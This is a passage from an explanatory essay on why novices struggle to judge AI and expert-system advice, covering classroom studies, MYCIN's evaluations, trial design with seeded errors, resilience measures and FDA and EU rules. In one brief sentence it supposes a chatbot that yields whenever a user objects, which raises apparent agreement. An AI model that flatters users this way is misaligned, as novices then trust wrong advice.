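The calculation with 1,000 users assumed that the user knew how often people recover after wrong advice, which novices usually don't. If a novice believes the figure is 30 percent instead of 75, one recovery will raise their belief that the advice was right to 88 percent instead of 74. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sore throats knows that most clear up, while a novice may remember only a few, and may have taken something for each.

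Novices may also judge the advice too early because they don't know that wrong advice can cause harm later. A cleared printer jam can return if the user never learned that damp paper caused it. A taxpayer who files under the wrong status may receive a refund promptly and hear from the tax office only much later. An expert knows which problems come back and when to look for them.

The user also needs to know what a good result looks like. The copier users who mistook a correct master copy for a failed job did not know this. *Following instructions* (Amerine and Bilmes, 1988) describes similar trouble among third-grade pupils, who were videotaped doing science experiments from instruction sheets. In one experiment, the pupils sprinkled pepper on a cup of water and dipped in a soapy finger, which should send the pepper to the edge. On the first try, most of it moved to the edge, but a few flakes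 sank. One pupil shouted "success!" and another objected that the pepper was going to the bottom. After a remark from the teacher, the class agreed that the experiment had worked.

A pupil then suggested using small pieces of paper instead of pepper. Most of the class thought this wouldn't work. Again some pieces moved to the edge and some sank, but this time almost everyone called it a failure. The pupils had judged two mixed results by what they expected to see. Similarly, a user whose rash has half faded after a week might count the cream as a success because the chatbot said it would help.

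### The lucky pan

Another experiment in the same classroom shows how people can credit a result to the wrong cause. The pupils pushed a napkin into the bottom of a plastic tumbler, turned the tumbler upside down, plunged it straight into a pan of water and lifted it straight out. If they did this properly, the napkin stayed dry. They worked in pairs at two pans that were the same in every way that mattered.

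As one child was about to use one of the pans, classmates urged the child to use the other because it was "luckier". Amerine and Bilmes were not sure why they thought so, but shortly before, a child at one pan had failed while a child at the other had succeeded. The child took the advice and succeeded. The next two children both rushed for the lucky pan. The slower one had to use the other pan and succeeded too, but this didn't change anyone's mind. In the next pair, the second child waited for the lucky pan to become free, and nobody used the unlucky one again. By avoiding it, the pupils lost any further chance to discover that it worked.

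An adult who knows about trapped air can immediately rule out the choice of pan as a cause. To someone without that knowledge, the pan is as plausible a cause as anything else. Amerine and Bilmes point out that a buyer choosing between two makes of car might sensibly ask how friends have fared with each. Suchman, who cites the lucky pan, considers it part of expertise to be able to separate relevant information from noise. A patient might rest, drink more water, take a tablet that a chatbot recommended, and then feel better. The patient has the same problem working out which of these helped.

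When an experiment failed, the children blamed what they had done or used. They attributed small bubbles to the brand of soap and illegible "invisible" writing to the type of paper. One child suggested that a classmate was holding a strip of paper in the wrong hand. The children sometimes doubted that the instructions were complete, but never that they were correct. According to Suchman, people generally prefer to explain a failure by how they carried out the instructions, as long as they regard the instructions as authoritative.

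The children were right to trust the instructions. Some had tipped the tumbler, and several had licked the salt off the toothpick they were supposed to write with. But they would have trusted a wrong instruction too, since they could always have found something in their own work to blame.

Novices who blame themselves are partly reasonable, because they are more likely to make mistakes in following advice. Suppose that in the medical example the user has a 30 percent chance of misapplying the advice, and that the outcome then doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. One failure should now lower the user's belief to 58 percent instead of 48. An expert who is sure of having followed the advice correctly can learn more from the same failure.

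### When experience produces skill

Some people do learn from results, including chess players and experienced nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when this happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment fails, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected to what is happening or about to happen, and people must have enough opportunity to learn them.

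Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that some infants were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular incidents identified a range of signs the nurses had relied on, a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. By contrast, experts on politics and economics did no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting long-term political events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such events are too complex for anyone to predict, however experienced.

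Novices mostly fail the second condition because they see too few results in any one subject. There are valid signs that advice about appendicitis is wrong, but a person has appendicitis at most once. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache, a tenancy agreement and a boiler gets one result in each subject. The only thing these consultations have in common is the chatbot's manner, and a confident tone is a poor cue if the chatbot uses it for right and wrong answers alike.

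In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein call these "wicked environments", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. They also repeat his example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between. The patients he had picked out became ill because he had infected them, and each case strengthened his faith in his intuition.

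Users can also misjudge an advisory system's value from its results. If it sends every mild case to a doctor, users who would have recovered anyway may credit the referral. And if users drop a system after one bad result, they won't see the good advice it would have given them later.

Users can't rely on their own confidence to tell whether they have learned anything. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. The engineers who used Will's faulty system were confident in its wrong answer too. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality, so evidence that is "both redundant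 and flimsy" tends to make people too sure. Ten recoveries from ten colds would be evidence of this kind.

Experts have gaps too. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with firm figures, such as money owed by customers, but much weaker at recognizing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. An organization that lets its experts overrule a system should ask whether they have had reliable feedback on that type of case, since years in the profession don't guarantee it.

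### Rating an adviser with and without feedback

Users often get no usable result and still have to decide whether to consult the same adviser again. They then seem to rely on how much the adviser agrees with them. Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice* describes experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which two advisers were equally accurate but one agreed with the participants more often. That adviser had more influence on participants when they received no feedback.

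Judging advisers by how often they agree with you can be sensible, because people who are usually right will usually agree with each other. In one of Jaquiery's experiments, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with the difficulty set so that they were right about 71 percent of the time. An adviser who was right 80 percent of the time agreed with them on 62.6 percent of trials, and one who was right 60 percent of the time agreed on 54.2 percent. The better adviser did agree more often, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produced only about an eight-point difference in agreement.

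The rule fails for people who know less. With the same two advisers, a user who is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions would agree with both equally often. A user who holds a common misconception and is right 40 percent of the time would agree with the better adviser on 44 percent of questions and with the worse one on 48 percent. If this user relied on agreement, they would choose the worse adviser. A chatbot that gives in whenever the user objects would score even higher on agreement.

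When people do get clear feedback, one bad mistake by an adviser may not put them off its advice permanently. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants forecast a river's level to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds, participants made a forecast, saw advice, revised their forecast and then learned the actual level. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm and half from a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost 30 percent of a participant's starting money, but the rest of the advice was good.

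Earlier research had found that people often abandon algorithms faster than human advisers after seeing them make a mistake. Leffrang and colleagues did not find a larger drop in use of the algorithm's advice than of the expert's immediately after an error, and use of the algorithm's advice then rose more. The analysis included only 87 people, too few to rule out a moderate early drop. Everyone also saw the same bad first forecast, so it is unclear how much of the later rise was recovery from the error rather than growing familiarity with the task. Participants saw within seconds how many centimetres each forecast was off, whereas a patient who follows a chatbot's advice rarely gets such exact feedback.

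### Judging one's own performance with AI

Users also have to judge how well they are doing with the system's help, and they can be wrong even on simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI on 33 percent of a set of simple tasks, but participants used it on 47 percent. The experiment found no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort. The tasks were not requests for specialist advice, so the result doesn't show how people judge such advice. But people can notice time and effort directly, unlike the correctness of a diagnosis.

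Older research suggests that weak performers overrate themselves most. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Kruger and Dunning's finding that students in the bottom quarter placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, considers that account too crude. He reads the research as showing that language models often improve people's work in the short term but make them worse at judging their own performance. The models also weaken the usual relationship between skill and confidence. If so, when an employee has used AI, a manager can learn less from the employee's confidence and is less able to judge from a polished report whether its author understood the subject. Koch presents this as a working model based on other people's studies, so it still needs direct testing.

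### Whether reliance costs people their skill

Novices could in principle overcome the problem by learning the subject as they use the system, but this probably depends on what is left for them to practise. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that quick, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, and that this affects novices especially. People may also mistake information from a system for their own knowledge. The research reports small to moderate declines in judgment accuracy and in awareness of one's own thinking among people who routinely hand work over and seldom evaluate themselves.

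The review's purpose was to collect negative effects, so it can't show how they compare with the benefits. The declines it reports are also tied to a particular way of using AI, so people who question the answers may do better.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* argues that the features students like in AI tutors, such as immediate answers and smooth conversation, may undermine learning by removing useful struggle. It draws on research by Bjork and Bjork, who found that students mistake being able to recall something now for having learned it. A company that chooses a training system by its trainees' ratings could therefore choose the one that teaches them least.

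There is also evidence that people can learn while using AI. The quiz players who got better at choosing between disagreeing AI systems did so under the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe. However, they learned only which adviser to believe, and they already knew a good deal about the quiz subjects.

The worry about experts is that they will lose skill when a system takes over the practice. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about acquiring skill, so they don't show that experts would lose it without a further assumption. The declines in the scoping review are in how well people monitor and judge their thinking, not in specialist skills such as reading X-rays. The risk seems clearer for the next generation. The very experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. Trainees who always see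 a suggestion first will have fewer answers of their own to compare with the eventual diagnosis.

A hospital could keep some of that practice by having trainees commit to a reading before they see the system's. They would then need to find out what the biopsy or a later scan showed. If their only feedback is the system's answer, they will learn to agree with it even when it is wrong.

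## How to test a system with novice users

Because novices learn so little from results, someone else has to find out beforehand whether they can rely on a system. This requires a trial using cases whose right answers the testers already know. Developers naturally start by measuring how often the system is right, but that doesn't account for the facts novices enter or what they do with the advice.

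In *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) distinguished verification, "building the system right", from validation, "building the right system". They argued that no model is absolutely valid, because its acceptance depends on the intended use and user. A program that works well when physicians answer its questions therefore needs a new test before patients use it, even if its code hasn't changed. O'Keefe and O'Leary also warned that an attractive interface can make wrong advice seem more credible.

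### The MYCIN evaluations

MYCIN's developers describe three evaluations in *The Problem of Evaluation*. In the first, which Shortliffe reported in 1974, five infectious-disease faculty members and fellows at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case through MYCIN, then read printouts of the questions and advice for the other 14. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75 percent. The reviewers complained that the printouts gave them no feel for the patients. They also knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter.

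In the second study, ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, received copies of the patients' charts. Approval was again about 75 percent. Some took more than a year to return their forms, although the developers had paid them a small fee.

The developers had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 percent of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients, but they didn't know what score a human expert would get. In the third study, on meningitis, they mixed MYCIN's recommendations for ten patients with those of nine people, who ranged from faculty members to a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all the recommendations without knowing which came from the program. Faculty members scored 70 to 80 percent at best, and MYCIN did about as well as the experts.

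On average, two of the specialists agreed on whether a treatment was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. For 53 of the 100 recommendations, neither side had a two-thirds majority.

In the third study, specialists who didn't know the source of the advice rated MYCIN's about as highly as that of Stanford's own experts, at least for these ten patients. The study did not test whether users would enter the right facts, understand the questions or notice a wrong recommendation. The developers had divided the introduction of an expert system into nine steps, and these studies belonged to the fourth, a structured test of performance. The fifth step tested whether the intended users found the program acceptable, and the developers wrote that essentially no expert system had been through it. Even that step would not show whether novices could use a program correctly, because they may find it acceptable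 while entering the wrong facts.

### Users, cases and right answers

A trial with novices should start from a written statement of who will use the system and for which problems. The testers then recruit people who fit that description, screening them by their experience with the problem rather than their skill with computers. Colleagues are cheaper to recruit, but they may already know what input the system needs. If the organization might restrict the system to experienced users, the testers also need a group of experienced users, which could double the cost of recruitment.

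The testers also need a right answer for each test case. MYCIN's developers decided against using patients' outcomes, which are a poor guide to whether the treatment was right. A panel of experts who answer independently is a reasonable substitute. The experts will disagree on some cases. The testers can drop those, but the rest will be easier than the cases users bring in practice.

Participants should then describe the cases to the system themselves, as they did in the Oxford study. That study used written scenarios, which are cheap and the same for everyone, but they supply words and facts that a novice might not have come up with. Testers could instead use an actor who plays the patient, or a copier with a real fault. This costs more, and the results are harder to compare because participants will notice different things. Testing people on their own problems is the most realistic, but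 an expert must examine every problem to establish the right answer.

### Seeded errors and cases out of range

A good system makes too few mistakes for a small trial to measure how often novices detect them. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, testers would need about 800 consultations to see 40 errors. They can instead plant errors in its advice. The best errors to plant are ones the system has made before, because users would catch an absurd error too easily.

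To seed an error in a rule-based system, the testers can alter a rule. Seeding errors in a chatbot is harder, because the model may correct the wrong advice when a participant questions it. The testers can instruct the model to defend the error, but it may then concede mistakes less readily than the real product does. Alternatively, they can show a fixed reply, but this prevents any further conversation. With either type of system, they should also run consultations without seeded errors to find out how accurate the advice normally is.

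The share of wrong advice matters too. If a third of the answers are wrong, participants may become more suspicious than ordinary users would be, but if only one in 20 is wrong, the trial needs many more consultations.

Some test cases should fall outside the system's subject, such as a broken bone for a program that covers only infections. The system should decline to advise on these cases, and if it doesn't, the user should look for help elsewhere. Testers should score these cases separately, because a system can do well on its own subject and still give confident advice on others.

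### What to compare and record

The testers should assign participants at random to work with the system, without it, or with a human consultant. They should also test the system on its own.

| Condition | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with whatever they normally use | How well they do now | Another group of participants |
| The system alone, with complete descriptions by experts | The advice it can give at its best | Experts' time to write the descriptions |
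| Novices with the system | What users will get in practice | A large group, to include enough seeded errors |
| Novices with a human consultant | How well they would do with an expert | Consultants' time |

Suppose that novices reach the right decision 50 percent of the time with their usual resources, and 80 percent with a human consultant. The system by itself is right 90 percent of the time. When novices describe the cases, its advice is right only 75 percent of the time, and their final decisions are right 65 percent of the time. Poor descriptions lower accuracy by 15 percentage points, and what users do with the advice lowers it by another ten. The system helps novices, but much less than a consultant does. Someone who knew only the 90 percent figure would wrongly conclude that the system could replace the consultant.

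To explain such losses, the testers should record:

- faulty inputs, meaning facts that the user omitted, misworded or got wrong;
- how often users accepted right advice and, separately, how often they accepted wrong advice;
- whether the final decision was right;
- how confident the user was in it.

Finding faulty inputs is the slowest part, since someone who knows the subject has to compare each transcript with the case.

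The testers also have to decide whether to ask participants for an answer before they see the advice. A first answer shows whether the advice changed their minds. But answering first can make people less likely to accept wrong advice, so the trial may make the system look safer than it will be in normal use. Asking only half of the participants for a first answer would show how much difference it makes.

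MYCIN's developers recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, because a new rule could spoil previously good advice. A chatbot's developers could do the same with novices' opening messages. The rest of a saved conversation is less useful, because the chatbot's questions may change when the model is updated.

### Protecting participants

Testers should use seeded errors only in invented cases, so that nobody acts on them, and should tell participants beforehand that some of the advice may be wrong. The warning will probably make participants more watchful than ordinary users, so the trial may overstate how many errors users catch. Withholding the warning would give a more realistic result, but the testers would have to justify the deception to an ethics committee. If participants bring their own problems, an expert should check the advice before they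 leave. The testers should also stop a session if the participant becomes distressed.

The tester should debrief participants before they go home, going through every seeded error and explaining the right answer. If participants heard only that some advice was wrong, they would have to guess which. Asking them to restate each correction in their own words would show whether they had understood it. The tester should also tell them that the errors were chosen to be hard to spot, and how often the real system is wrong, so that they don't leave with too low an opinion of themselves or of the system. They should then have the chance to withdraw their data. Debriefing lengthens every session, but the tester can use the time to ask which errors the participant had suspected.

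### A stress test for users

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (November 2026) proposes standard measures for such trials. Its author, Shaoshan Liu, defines resilience as how well people preserve or recover their performance when the AI's advice becomes unreliable. He tried the measures on public data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants.

One measure is for a lasting fall in the quality of advice. It divides a person's performance in each period after the change by their performance before it. If *pₖ* is this ratio in period *k*, and there are *K* periods of equal length, functional resilience is

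*FR* = 1 − (1/*K*) Σ max(0, 1 − *pₖ*)

An *FR* of 1 means that performance never fell below its earlier level. In a chess study, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80 to 20 percent after the 20th of 30 trials. Participants chose a good move 69.6 percent of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8 percent in the next five, and 32.8 percent in the last five. Dividing the two later rates by the first gives ratios of 0.30 and 0.47, which average to an *FR* of 0.385. The moves that participants chose before seeing the advice did not show the same fall. Liu also checked for full recovery, and only four of the 48 participants with a high enough starting level got back to 90 percent of it.

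When wrong advice is mixed with right advice, Liu uses three other measures, calculated only from the cases with wrong advice. *B⁻* is the share of first answers that are right, *CP⁻* is the share of final answers that are right, and Δ⁻ is the difference between them. He also uses the two measures in the last two rows of the table, which describe how people used the advice.

| | Judging art | Dermatology |
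|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 non-experts | 223 professionals |
| Right before seeing wrong advice (*B⁻*) | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right afterwards (*CP⁻*) | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change (Δ⁻), with 95% interval | −17.2 points (−20.2 to −14.3) | −7.1 points (−9.0 to −5.3) |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |

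Participants in both studies judged 24 cases, five of them with wrong advice. The professionals averaged 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. Liu treats the difference between the studies as purely descriptive, because the tasks and the people differed. The professionals also used right advice much less, so they may simply have been more reluctant to change their answers.

The art study shows the same trade-off across individuals. People who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting performance with right advice alongside any measure of resilience. Otherwise, a design could score well on resilience just by discouraging people from using the system.

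The other two studies show why a trial needs several measures. In a trip-planning study with 258 people, final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21 to 72 percent across six versions of the task. But people's first answers had varied about as much, and accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points on average after the advice. Without the first answers, the testers might have blamed the advice for errors caused by the difficulty of the task. In a logical-reasoning study with 249 people, a tutorial helped participants who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately, but it made no measurable difference to how well they did when the advice was wrong.

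Liu had examined these datasets while developing his measures, so a new trial still has to confirm that the measures work. They are also not ideal for novices. The ratio becomes unstable when the starting level is low, and Liu left chess players below 30 percent out of the individual results. A novice who is right only 10 percent of the time can lose at most ten percentage points, so Δ⁻ will look small even if the novice follows every wrong recommendation. The measures also start from a case researchers have prepared, so testers have to separately measure the errors novices make when describing a case.

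### How many errors to seed

Suppose novices catch 12 of 40 seeded errors, a rate of 30 percent. If 40 people each saw one error, so that the trials were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval by Wilson's method would run from about 18 to 45 percent, so the true rate could be 20 percent or 40 percent.

Now suppose eight people saw five errors each. A suspicious person may catch most of the five and a trusting person none, so another trial with the same person adds less information than a trial with someone new. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's trials. With five trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 40 trials provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 14 to 53 percent. The result would also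 be less certain if everyone saw the same five errors, because those five might be unusually easy or hard to catch.

It would take around 320 people, each shown one error, to narrow the interval to about five points either side of 30 percent. Even if none of 100 users misses an emergency, the true rate of missed emergencies could be as high as 3 percent.

### How the rules treat competence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software for health professionals differently from software for patients. It explains its approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document of January 29. By law, software that supports a professional's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

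1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data the software needs, how its developers built it and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and says some developers may need to test whether users can do the review.

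Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces an FDA example of software that resembles MYCIN. The software uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to suggest a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But meningitis is an emergency, so MYCIN's advice on it would probably fail the fourth criterion.

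Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device even if it explains them well, although FDA does not enforce all the device rules for some lower-risk functions. It makes sense to distinguish these users from professionals, since novices can rarely check the basis of a recommendation. However, a licence is only a rough guide to domain experience. FDA's definition of a health professional includes dentists and clinical social workers, who may be novices at choosing an antibiotic for meningitis. Even professionals who can review a recommendation may miss an error in it, as many radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

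On August 18, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges that some users might not be able to identify incorrect outputs, and asks whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes the advice any less directive. FDA is considering an assessment similar to the one physicians go through, and may accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring would have to actively look for errors, because novices can't report the ones they don't notice.

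*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) stresses that FDA's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. Comments were due October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on November 3 that FDA had received hundreds.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure competence. The share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch would be better evidence than a training course. Article 26 doesn't apply to people who use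 a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so patients at home may have no competent overseer.

These requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, generally including medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

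### Release, restriction or referral

The organization should decide before the trial which results would justify release. It should base these thresholds on how well people do without the system and how well they do with a human consultant. MYCIN's developers set their 90 percent target without such a comparison, and it turned out that their own experts couldn't reach it.

An organization can release a system to novices if they make clearly better decisions with it than with their usual resources, by more than chance would explain. It should check the dangerous cases separately, because decisions can improve on average despite a few very harmful errors. On problems outside the system's range, most users should end up looking for help elsewhere. Novices don't need to catch most of the seeded errors if the system is rarely wrong and its mistakes do little harm or soon become obvious, as when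 a printer still won't print after the user follows the advice.

Restricting the system to experienced users makes sense if they do much better with it than novices do, and better than they themselves do without it. If experienced users accept as much wrong advice as novices and enter equally poor descriptions, the restriction would deprive novices of help without making anyone safer. If novices do worse mainly because they misunderstand the questions, the developers should rewrite the questions and test again before excluding novices.

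Compulsory referral is the better choice if the system helps with most problems but novices miss errors on a few dangerous ones. The system should trigger the referral, since novices may not realize that they need an expert. Testers must try the trigger on novices' own descriptions, which may leave out the fact that should set it off, such as the sudden start of a headache. The organization also needs enough experts to see the people the system refers. If novices still make worse decisions with the system than without it after the organization has added better questions and a referral rule, it should not offer them the system.
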